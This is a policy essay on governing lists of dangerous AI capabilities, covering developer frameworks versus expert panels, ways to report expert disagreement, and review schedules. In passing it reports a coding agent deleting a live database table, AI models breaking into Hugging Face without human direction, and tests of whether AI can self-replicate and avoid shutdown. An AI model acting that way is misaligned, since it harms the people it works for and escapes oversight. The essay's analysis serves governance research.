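| Thresholds for training computation should identify systems that need more scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Models with openly available weights should have separate thresholds | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.67 | 1.46 |
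| Capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

The third row matters most here because it concerns outside oversight. Private-sector respondents supported notifying a public body, but much less strongly than other groups did. The samples are small. All five private-sector averages match twelfths (−0.17 is −2/12, for example), so they may come from as few as 12 people. "Private sector" also covers any business, not only AI developers.

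Experts have no democratic mandate either, which is the main problem with arguing that they are more legitimate than developers. The survey's experts wanted input from academics (1.43) more than from the people most affected (1.04) or the general public (0.66), and some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. Elected legislatures have the strongest claim to decide what risk is acceptable, with experts advising them on the facts.

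### How the company frameworks scored

The grading by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, gives the most detailed picture of what developers' own judgement has produced. It was first published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. The researchers used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally important areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

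Each framework received a mark on each criterion, from 0% if it didn't mention the subject to 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Two researchers assigned the initial marks and two others checked them for consistency. They published their reasons for all 780 marks.

| Company | Overall score | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
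| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that matched the highest score any company received on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could promise far more by copying what their competitors have written.

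Of the areas assessed, identifying risks is the closest to making a list. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on committing to look for previously unknown types of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI had committed to more in its 2023 framework, where it set up a dedicated workstream for finding and adding new categories of risk and warned that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

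These scores measure written promises. A company with careful staff and a short document would do badly, while one that set a threshold far too high could still earn marks for having it. The results depend on what the grader counts. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in these scores, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it considered a wider range of evidence. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Some of the grades are out of date because Anthropic and Meta have replaced the versions of their frameworks that the researchers marked.

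Even if the 18% grade were fair, it wouldn't show that an expert panel would do better. The benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience, and there is no list from an expert panel to grade against it.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more cautious, calling the frameworks' effectiveness "uncertain". Most of the frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and no standardised external audits exist. Earlier voluntary commitments offer a rough guide to what might happen. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. The poor result on model weights is a bad sign for capability lists, because protecting the weights from theft is one of the main safeguards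 that a dangerous capability is supposed to trigger.

### The case for developers

Developers have information that an expert panel lacks. They can watch a capability emerge during training, run unpublished tests, and see how a model behaves without its safeguards.

Developers can also act on what they see much faster than expert panels can. The 272-expert study took three months to complete its three rounds of ratings, while OpenAI published its warning about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion. If a new model learned to evade a common security system, a developer could add that skill to its list the same week.

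Developers' lists have also bound them in practice, and Astra is the best example. Under OpenAI's framework, when a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until its safeguards meet the standard for that level. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August 2026. On 1 September it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began a limited release, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI restricted a valuable product under its own rule, without an outside panel requiring it to.

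This is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on an inconvenient entry. It is much weaker evidence on whether developers choose the right entries, because almost any panel would have listed cyber attacks too. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it, and made the final decision on how to respond.

OpenAI also had strong reasons to be careful regardless of its framework, because the break-in at Hugging Face had happened only weeks before. But Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models as a precaution in 2025, before any comparable incident, which suggests that the lists had some effect of their own.

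### The objections to panels

Experts who volunteer for a panel may be more worried than those who don't. One remedy is to have others nominate the experts. For example, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel that advises on the International AI Safety Report. But this replaces self-selection with selection by governments, and some of those governments have AI industries to protect.

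Including panel members who work for AI companies raises the opposite worry, but the experts in the OECD survey wanted companies to contribute (1.12). The International AI Safety Report offers a workable compromise. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it before publication, but the independent writers decided which comments to accept. A panel could similarly take evidence from company staff without giving them a vote.

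Getting access to models is a more serious obstacle, though outsiders sometimes manage it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and an external evaluation of Astra involving the UK's AI Security Institute. This access depends largely on the developer's goodwill. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies 0% on committing not to interfere with what outside evaluators write.

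A panel also needs less access than this objection implies. Its members can decide that a capability would be dangerous without knowing whether the latest model has it, just as the scientists in Beijing drew a red line against AI systems that copy themselves without permission. The panel needs access mainly to learn of capabilities that nobody expected. Developers could be required to report those, which would do them little harm if the reports stayed confidential.

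Consensus can also produce a weak list. If a panel of 20 requires 80% support, any five members can keep a capability off the list, whether they are company employees or academics who consider the evidence too thin. Such splits are likely, since Ziosi and colleagues describe a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI because the technology changes so fast. The panel might then agree only on familiar dangers like biological weapons, which the major companies already list.

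A panel could reduce this problem by requiring less support to include a capability than to remove one. It might add a capability when eight of the 20 members consider it severe, and remove one only when 16 agree that it isn't. The list would be longer, and testers would spend more time on harmless entries. That may be better than missing a capability that could kill thousands of people, but the list would no longer represent consensus in the usual sense.

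### A shared minimum that companies can add to

The two approaches can be combined. A panel could write a minimum list that every developer must cover, and each developer could add to it at any time but remove only its own additions. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar structure, although no panel voted on its four compulsory risks.

For example, if a panel had put persuasion on the minimum list, OpenAI would have needed the panel's agreement to drop it in 2025. The panel wouldn't have to foresee everything, because Google DeepMind could still have added persuasion five months later if the panel had left it off.

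Anterola and colleagues propose the same structure for thresholds, with a common minimum and a shared way to measure it. Outsiders could use these to compare companies now, and an oversight body could enforce them later. Companies could still adopt stricter thresholds.

The main danger is that companies treat the floor as all they need to do, and the floor can be low. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues suggest a floor of progress at five times the earlier rate for at least three months, which they based on the least demanding of the companies' own thresholds.

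They then applied it to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, using an index that combines several benchmarks. Mythos scored 161, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's models had previously gained about 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times.

In April 2026, however, Anthropic's own threshold required only a doubling of the rate of progress, with AI plausibly responsible. On speed alone, Mythos exceeded Anthropic's figure but fell short of the common floor. This doesn't prove that Mythos crossed Anthropic's threshold, because Anthropic described a doubling as two years' progress in one year, and the comparison covers only four and a half months.

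Both thresholds amount to 12 extra months of progress. A year at double speed produces 24 months' worth, and three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months' worth. But a company using the common floor could let progress run at four times the normal speed indefinitely without triggering it.

A minimum standard built from what companies already accept will always have this weakness, because a stricter one would lose some company's agreement. A panel could avoid it by asking which capabilities could contribute to a catastrophe before looking at any existing list. This would probably be easier for a list than for thresholds, because the panel could include help with biological weapons without making the estimates that a numerical threshold would need.

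The rules around a minimum list also have to encourage companies to go beyond it. If a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, each capability it adds voluntarily exposes it to more fines. Legislators could address this by penalising failures on the minimum list and requiring only public disclosure for the capabilities companies add.

The panel could name the capabilities, but some decisions would still belong to people outside both the panel and the companies. Legislators could decide how much risk to accept from each capability. Developers would then run the tests, and someone else would check the results. For checking results, the experts in the OECD survey preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

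## How should a list report disagreement among experts?

For each capability, a list should report how many experts wanted to include it, how far apart their estimates were, and why they disagreed, since a single average shows none of this. The right way to report a disagreement also depends on its source, which may be the meaning of a question, the facts, the experts' values, or the chance of a very rare disaster.

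### Why an average is not enough

Suppose the experts on two ten-person panels estimate the chance that a certain capability will cause a catastrophe within five years. On panel A, everyone says 20%. On panel B, eight experts say 3% and two say 88%.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 20% |
| Median | 20% | 3% |
| Experts who put the chance above 10% | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

A government that saw only the means would treat the two panels alike. If it restricted any capability with more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would act on both results, even though eight of the ten experts on panel B put the chance far below 10%.

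A list that gives only the median has the opposite fault, because it can hide a minority's warning. On panel B, the median would stay at 3% whether the two worried experts said 4% or 99%. Those two might be wrong, or they might be the only members who have tested the newest models.

A confidence interval usually describes how precisely researchers know the average, not how closely the experts agree. In the 272-expert study, Saeri and colleagues gave an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around their average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, which could easily look like broad agreement. But if all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of the subject answered the question, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. (This is half the interval's width, 4.75 points, divided by 1.96 and multiplied by the square root of 120.) The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance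 between one expert's answer and the average, so some answers must have been far above 21.5% and others far below it.

A middling score on a list may mean that the experts are split, not that they agree the danger is moderate. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how vulnerable different groups were to each risk. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of group and risk with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

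### Four sources of disagreement

Experts sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently. In the 272-expert study, one participant argued that AI systems have no goals of their own and that any harm comes from human values built into them. Another described a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database during a task, and counted this as an AI pursuing a goal that conflicted with a human one. These two participants might expect the same number of such incidents and still rate the risk very differently. When organisers find a dispute like this, they should rewrite the definition and ask again. If they have no time for another round, they can publish separate ratings for each interpretation.

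Other disputes are about evidence. Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement over vulnerability as largely empirical, because better data could show who is exposed to a risk. Many disagreements about capabilities are also empirical. One of their experts predicted that by 2030 the best models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and gave this as a reason to expect catastrophic cyber attacks. A sceptic can test at least that prediction. In such cases a list should give the evidence each side relied on and the result that would settle the dispute. If some panellists have seen confidential test results, the organisers should say so, since the others couldn't take those results into account.

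Disputes about values need different treatment, because no test can settle them. Saeri and colleagues say most of the disagreement about responsibility is of this kind. Their example is whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harm caused by many AI systems interacting, which depends on how much blame a distant cause deserves. One expert compared AI to a knife and argued that if manufacturers were liable for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives. Another thought that developers are far more responsible than users, just as social media platforms are for the misinformation their users share.

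However, the study didn't measure how much of this disagreement was about values. Its definition of responsibility combined an actor's duty to reduce a risk, its ability to do so, and its part in causing the harm. The last two are partly factual, and the researchers acknowledge asking for only a single rating for all three. A panel making a list could avoid this by asking the factual questions separately. It could then report the remaining disagreement as a choice for legislators, such as how long to delay a useful cyber tool to reduce a given risk.

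Experts may agree about what will probably happen but not about rare extremes. Saeri and colleagues found that typical severity scores clustered around "substantial", but experts differed sharply on the chance of a catastrophe. They also found more disagreement about subjects with no historical record, including dangerous capabilities and misaligned AI, than about those with some record, such as cybercrime.

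When experts disagree about a small chance of severe harm, a list should report their estimates for the worst outcome separately and keep the outliers. A small difference between two low probabilities can greatly change the expected harm. If one expert sees a 1% chance of a million deaths and another sees a 0.01% chance, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 by the first estimate and 100 by the second.

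A single dispute can have several of these sources. To separate them, organisers could ask each person who voted against the majority whether they would change their vote if the majority were right about the facts. Someone who answers no probably disagrees about values.

### Charts of every answer

For each risk, Saeri and colleagues published a curve of the experts' average answers at each of the five levels of harm. The curve can't show whether every expert was unsure or each was fairly sure of something different. For example, its height at "catastrophic" would be the same for Panels A and B. The researchers have made their data public, so anyone can plot the individual answers.

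They also published three to five comments on each risk. One of their criteria was that a comment should reflect a pattern among several experts. This is sensible for illustrating typical reasoning but works badly for reporting dissent, because it would exclude a lone expert who had noticed something the others missed.

Luca Righetti's GovAI report on bioterrorism presents individual opinions more fully. Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review his estimates in March and April 2025. He names all eleven but doesn't reveal who gave which answer. For each step in his model, a chart shows every reviewer's range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which the reviewer thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

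Some of these ranges don't overlap, so each of those reviewers thought the other's entire range was probably wrong. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1% if AI models could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. The reviewers' medians were close to those estimates, at 0.1% and 0.6%. A report that gave only these figures would have suggested that everyone nearly agreed.

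Separate estimates for each step can also reveal disagreements that cancel out in the final figure. Suppose one reviewer thinks 10% of attackers will get through the first stage of an attack and 2% of those will get through the second, while another thinks the figures are 1% and 20%. Both estimate an overall chance of 0.2%, but they would put the strongest safeguards at different stages.

When participants in an accompanying survey judged whether a virus design capable of starting an epidemic already exists, their answers appeared to form two clusters. An average would have fallen between the clusters, at a figure few participants believed. Part of the split came from the wording. Some participants who were more than 95% sure such a design exists cited strains from past pandemics, which wouldn't necessarily cause a new one today. Many participants were also unsure whether to allow for public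 health measures. Righetti decided not to give these answers much weight, and readers can see why in the chart.

His method has limits. He deliberately chose subject experts with different views, so the spread of answers shows which positions exist but not how common they are. The reviewers had also read a draft of his reasoning, which he acknowledges may have drawn their answers towards his. A chart with 11 bars is easy to read, but one with 272 would not be, so a bar chart that counts how many experts gave each answer would suit a large panel better.

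### Disagreement in words

International reports usually describe disagreement in words. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) summarises the rules for what became the International AI Safety Report. According to this summary, the writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. They can include dissenting views if differences persist, but the summary doesn't require this. The rules themselves, in the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, give the chair the final decision.

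The interim edition from 2024 reported that some experts considered a loss of control over AI implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. It attributed the dispute to the lack of an agreed method for estimating the likelihood. That is a fair description of the positions, but it omits how many experts held each one.

The *Preliminary Report* (2026) from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its contents as "a broad consensus" and adds that nobody is expected to endorse every point. Bengio and colleagues include a similar disclaimer in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. These disclaimers protect individual members, but readers can't tell from them whether a particular finding had unanimous support or only just enough. The UN says its panel will also publish regular assessments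 and shorter thematic briefs, so the panel could still add this information.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal for how the panel should work, recommended including notes of dissenting opinions. It also recommended that an advisory council approve the final report by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not. With 30 people voting, 20 could approve a finding, and the other ten could explain why they disagreed. If approval had to be unanimous, a single objector could make the writers soften a sentence, which is also a weakness of the Singapore Consensus's method.

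But the proposal would also let the same two-thirds majority of the council change the report's wording to win political support. The council could then weaken a finding on which the scientists agreed, and notes of dissent would be most valuable in that case.

### The IPCC's confidence scale

The UK government said that the practice of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the principles behind the AI report. IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement on it as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels. When they can estimate a probability, they use a separate set of terms. For example, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%.

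Separate ratings for evidence and agreement would be more informative than "some experts" on a list of AI capabilities. A panel might report limited evidence but high agreement that a model could help a novice make a weapon. For a claim about AI persuasion, it might report robust evidence but low agreement, because the experts draw different conclusions from the same experiments. New experiments would help more in the first case than in the second. Both claims could be labeled "medium confidence", though, so a list should publish both ratings with the label.

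The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised the IPCC's emphasis on agreement in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). They argued that it draws attention to the expected outcome and away from extreme ones, which may matter more to governments. For example, the main range in the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise, 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists understood them too poorly to estimate. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but anyone who saw only the numbers could mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case.

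A list of AI capabilities could mislead people if it leaves out risks that experts disagree about. Suppose a panel agrees on the chance that criminals will misuse a model but not on the chance that the model will escape human control. If the panel publishes only the first number, readers may treat the second as zero. The panel should publish the range of estimates for both, even if the second runs from one in a million to one in three.

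### A Delphi study that looks for conflict

A policy Delphi, unlike an ordinary Delphi study, is meant to bring out disagreements and the assumptions behind them. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used one to study the future of AI governance in Europe. Of the 203 experts invited in spring 2024, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. The panel was deliberately mixed, with policymakers, academics, and staff of think tanks and campaign groups, but only two people from industry answered in the first round and one in the second.

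The researchers asked experts both how likely and how desirable an event was, such as the EU setting up citizens' panels on AI. The experts tended to see greater public participation as desirable but unlikely. A single question about support for the idea could have mixed up these two judgements. Someone who liked citizens' panels but expected them to fail might have given the same middling answer as someone who didn't care either way.

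A panel compiling a list could ask experts how likely a capability is to cause severe harm, and then whether developers should have to test for it. Two experts whose estimates of the likelihood differ a hundredfold might still agree that testing should be required, because even a small chance of disaster would justify the small expense of testing.

Ojanen and colleagues also graded the level of consensus instead of reporting only whether it existed. They called agreement above 80% high, above 70% medium and above 60% low. An entry that 75% of experts support would be graded medium and one with 95% support high, even if both passed the same rule for inclusion.

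To make room for new topics and new participants, the researchers did not show the panel the full first-round results or ask anyone to revise an answer. Their study therefore can't show whether hearing the other side would have changed anyone's mind.

The study did find notable agreement on one point, that the future success of European AI rules depends more on enforcement than on their technical details or original scope. This agreement is more convincing because the researchers weren't pressing the panel to reach it, but 29 people, almost none of them from industry, are a small basis for it.

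### What happens when the two sides argue

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the chance of various disasters. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. The two groups were still far apart after months of discussion. In the final forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

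Saeri and colleagues report in their introduction that this tournament's forecasters estimated a chance of "roughly" 3%. That figure is the experts' estimate. Their summary leaves out the superforecasters' estimate, which was about one-eighth as high.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a later project that used a more focused method, adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

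The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point. Most of the disagreement evidently didn't depend on anything the groups expected to learn by 2030.

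The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have very bad effects, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40%. This is partly because the question covered more outcomes, but the longer period probably matters too. People who seem to disagree about whether AI is dangerous may partly disagree about how soon. A list should state the period each estimate covers.

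These results are a reason not to keep running more rounds in the hope that everyone will eventually agree. But both projects dealt with extinction or similar disasters, which are among the hardest events to forecast, so argument may still help with other questions. A dispute about whether a model can break into a hospital network should be easier to settle, because researchers can test it.

### A model entry

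Here is how a list might report disagreement about the cyber capability described earlier. The panel of 20 and all the figures are invented.

| Part of the entry | What the list publishes |
|---|---|
| Definition | The model finds a previously unknown flaw in widely used server software and carries out a working intrusion with it, without expert guidance. |
| Share in favour of listing | 15 of 20 (75%). The panel had set a minimum of 70% before voting. In favour were 9 of 10 independent security researchers, 4 of 5 hospital and infrastructure managers, and 2 of 5 employees of AI companies. |
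| Spread of estimates | Chance that criminals with such a model shut down at least 50 hospitals for a week in 2028: lowest 0.1%, middle half of the panel 1% to 8%, median 3%, highest 40%. |
| Main reason in favour | Most criminal groups can't find such flaws themselves, so the model would remove their biggest obstacle. |
| Main reason against | Defenders can use the same model to find and repair the flaws first, and restrictions could delay their access. |
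| Source of the disagreement | Mostly evidence about whether defenders can keep up, and partly values, over how much delay is acceptable. |
| Dissent | Four of the five opponents write that developers should control who uses the model instead of restricting the capability. The fifth considers the evidence too thin. |
| Evidence that would change minds | Three opponents would support listing if attackers with the model still succeeded twice as often when defenders had it too. Six supporters would withdraw if defenders repaired 90% of the flaws before anyone exploited them. |

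The 20 estimates behind this example have a mean of 7.4%, more than twice the median, because one expert said 35% and another said 40%. Without those two, the mean would be 4%. The full entry should include a chart with one dot for each expert, so readers can see the two high estimates and look up the reasons for them.

In the breakdown by group, company employees were less keen than the others on listing the capability, just as private-sector respondents in the OECD survey were less keen on notifying a public body. Five employees are too few to represent the industry, but readers should know if most of the opposition comes from people whose employers would bear the cost, even though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

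The dissenters should write their own statement, since the majority might summarise their views badly. Limiting the statement's length and reporting how many members support it would stop one eloquent member from appearing to speak for half the panel.

The last row is the most useful for planning research. If tests produced the first result and the three opponents switched sides as promised, support would rise to 18 of 20. If tests produced the second and the six supporters withdrew, support would fall to nine, well below the minimum. Both conditions depend on how well defenders do when everyone has the model, which is unknown, so researchers should test that first.

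### Does visible dissent give people an excuse to do nothing?

A company that doesn't want to pay for safeguards, or a government that wants to postpone a law, could quote the five opponents and say that experts are divided. This is a serious worry because tobacco companies spent decades exaggerating scientific doubt about smoking to delay regulation.

Hiding the dissent would be a poor defence, however, because panel members can talk to journalists. If five of them revealed that they had voted no, a supposedly united panel would lose much of its credibility, and readers would have reason to doubt even the entries on which everyone had agreed.

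A better protection is to decide before the vote what its result will require. If developers must test for any capability with at least 70% support, the model entry takes effect with its 75%, and dissenters can't suspend it. They can still influence what happens next, and in this case they have a good argument for giving vetted defenders access to the model.

Disagreement about the size of a risk is also a weak argument for ignoring it. Even the eight less worried experts on panel B saw a 3% chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe means a million deaths, their estimate implies 30,000 expected deaths, which is more than enough to justify testing. A company that used their view as an excuse for ignoring the risk would have to explain why a 3% chance was acceptable.

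An author can publish wide disagreement and still make a recommendation, as Righetti does in GovAI's bioterrorism report. His reviewers gave very different estimates, and he says some of the uncertainty cannot be removed. He nevertheless concludes that the capabilities in his scenarios would justify targeted safeguards, but not measures that would block most of AI's benefits for medicine.

A company could still quote the five opponents and leave out the other 15 experts. But the published entry would give both numbers, so a journalist or regulator could quickly correct the claim.

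## How can a shared list stay current, and how much of it can be public?

A shared list can stay current if a standing panel reviews it on a fixed schedule, and sooner when something important happens, such as a model completing an attack that no earlier model could. Most of the list can be public, except for details that would help an attacker. Keeping those secret makes it harder for outsiders to check the list.

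### How quickly experts' answers go out of date

Saeri and colleagues collected their 272 experts' answers from September to November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. In April 2026, before those results came out, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

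This doesn't show that the panel was wrong, because the experts had rated a broad category of harm over five years. But they couldn't take the result into account, and their answers were seven to nine months old when the study came out. If a panel made a list at that speed, the old answers would be 19 to 21 months old if the list was revised after one year, and 31 to 33 months old if it was revised after two.

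AI capabilities can change a lot between reviews. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. A panel that reviewed its list in March 2025 and again in March 2027 would have missed the whole change.

Progress may also be speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, two years between reviews would bring as much progress as almost four years at the earlier pace. The estimate is based on one company's models and one index of benchmark scores, so it may not hold for every capability on a list.

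The headings on a list stay current much longer than the tests and thresholds under them. Cyber-offence was on Shevlane's list in 2023 and still belongs on any list today, but the tests for it are becoming outdated. AISI expects that simulated networks without defences will soon be too easy to show which of the strongest models is better at hacking. A panel might therefore need to revise its tests and thresholds every few months, even if it reconsiders the headings only once a year.

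### How well do experts anticipate new capabilities?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In one survey, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel predicted the best score any model would achieve on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

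OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. In a September 2025 paper, it had found that both experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

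The experts underestimated the programming score by only about three problems. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

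Forecasters also sometimes overestimate AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis of predictions on a forecasting website, found that forecasts that were too optimistic about AI progress tended to miss by a lot. In the laboratory trial described earlier, most forecasters overestimated how much language models would help novices. Experts may therefore underestimate how fast test scores will rise but overestimate how much higher-scoring models help people do something dangerous.

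The median forecast is therefore a poor guide to when testing for a listed capability should begin. In the institute's survey, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, almost twice the median expert's figure. A panel could ask its members when they expect a capability to appear and have the tests ready by the date by which a quarter of them expect it. Developers might then spend money on a test too soon, but if the panel waits for the median date, the capability could appear before anyone is testing for it.

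### Regular reviews by a standing panel

A standing panel can answer the same question repeatedly, so readers can see how opinion changes. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's new answers to a question it first answered in summer 2025. The organisers can also check old forecasts against what happened to see which members are usually right.

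Changes in membership can make the results misleading. If 10 of 20 members left and more worried people replaced them, the average rating would rise even if nobody had changed their mind. The organisers should report the ratings of continuing members separately and recruit replacements with similar expertise.

Very frequent reviews can also lower the quality of the work. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests of its models from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. A panel would have the same problem, since three rounds of a Delphi study can take three months. One full review a year, with a smaller group checking tests and thresholds every six months, would be more realistic.

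### Events that trigger an early review

The panel should publish a list of events that require an early review, so that nobody can delay a review because the timing is inconvenient. All four examples in this table come from 2026.

| Event | Example | What the panel would reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes a test that no model had passed before | Mythos Preview completes AISI's simulated attack in April | Whether the cyber threshold and its tests are still adequate |
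| A developer improves an existing model | A newer version of Mythos Preview completes the attack in six of ten attempts a month later | Whether earlier test results still apply |
| A model causes a serious incident | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face in July | Whether the entry covers attacks that no person ordered |
| A developer announces that it has met a threshold | Anthropic says in November that it has met its threshold for automated research | Whether other developers are close, and whether the safeguards are ready |

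A panel that reacted only to new models would have missed the result in the second row. The newer version also completed another simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that large jumps in capability don't always come with a new release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes as one limitation of the company's own assessment.

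A developer's announcement may come too late to be a useful trigger. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though METR agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

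Anthropic has admitted that it didn't always notice immediately when progress sped up, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Outside testers and a minority of the panel, such as five of its 20 members, should therefore also be able to call for a review.

Events like these should start a review without deciding its outcome. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. A small group of security specialists could examine the evidence within two weeks and make a provisional change to the list, which the full panel would confirm or reverse at its next review.

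### Removing entries

The panel should remove an entry if the capability turns out to be harmless, if defences make it much less dangerous, or if another entry covers it. It should not remove an entry just because every new model has the capability. If all the leading models can find flaws in old hospital software, restricting one of them achieves little, but the hospitals are still vulnerable. The panel could keep the entry and address it to hospitals and governments instead of AI developers.

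The panel could also downgrade an entry, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint". According to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had decided that the early levels of this capability didn't need stronger safeguards, so reaching them would lead only to more testing and preparation.

Every entry should stay in force until the panel votes to remove it, even if the panel misses a review. If entries expired unless renewed, as some laws do, the list could lose one because the panel ran out of money or couldn't agree on a meeting date.

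Readers should be able to find out what the panel removed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a good model, although it records safety goals rather than capabilities. It keeps each old goal's original wording, status and dates. One goal, on finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards, has a completion date of 6 October 2026 and a removal date of 19 October. A capability list could also include the panel's vote and reasons for each removal.

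Version numbers would help as well. The panel could change the list's number from 2.0 to 3.0 when it adds or removes an entry, and from 2.0 to 2.1 when it changes only the wording. A developer could then state that it had tested a model against version 2.1, and readers could see what the test covered.

### A comparison with the US list of dangerous pathogens

The US government already maintains a list of this kind for biology, called the select agents and toxins list. It covers pathogens and poisons that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture, such as the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus and ricin. Laboratories generally have to register before holding them. A 2002 law requires the health and agriculture departments to review their parts of the list at least every two years. For human diseases, the criteria include how severe the illness is, how easily it spreads, and whether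 vaccines or treatments exist.

The departments usually propose changes, invite public comments, and then publish a decision with their reasons. They can also act faster. In November 2021 the health department added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. The change took effect immediately, and the public could comment afterwards. An AI panel could copy both procedures. It could also reconsider an entry when a new defence makes the threat less serious, as the departments do when there is a new treatment.

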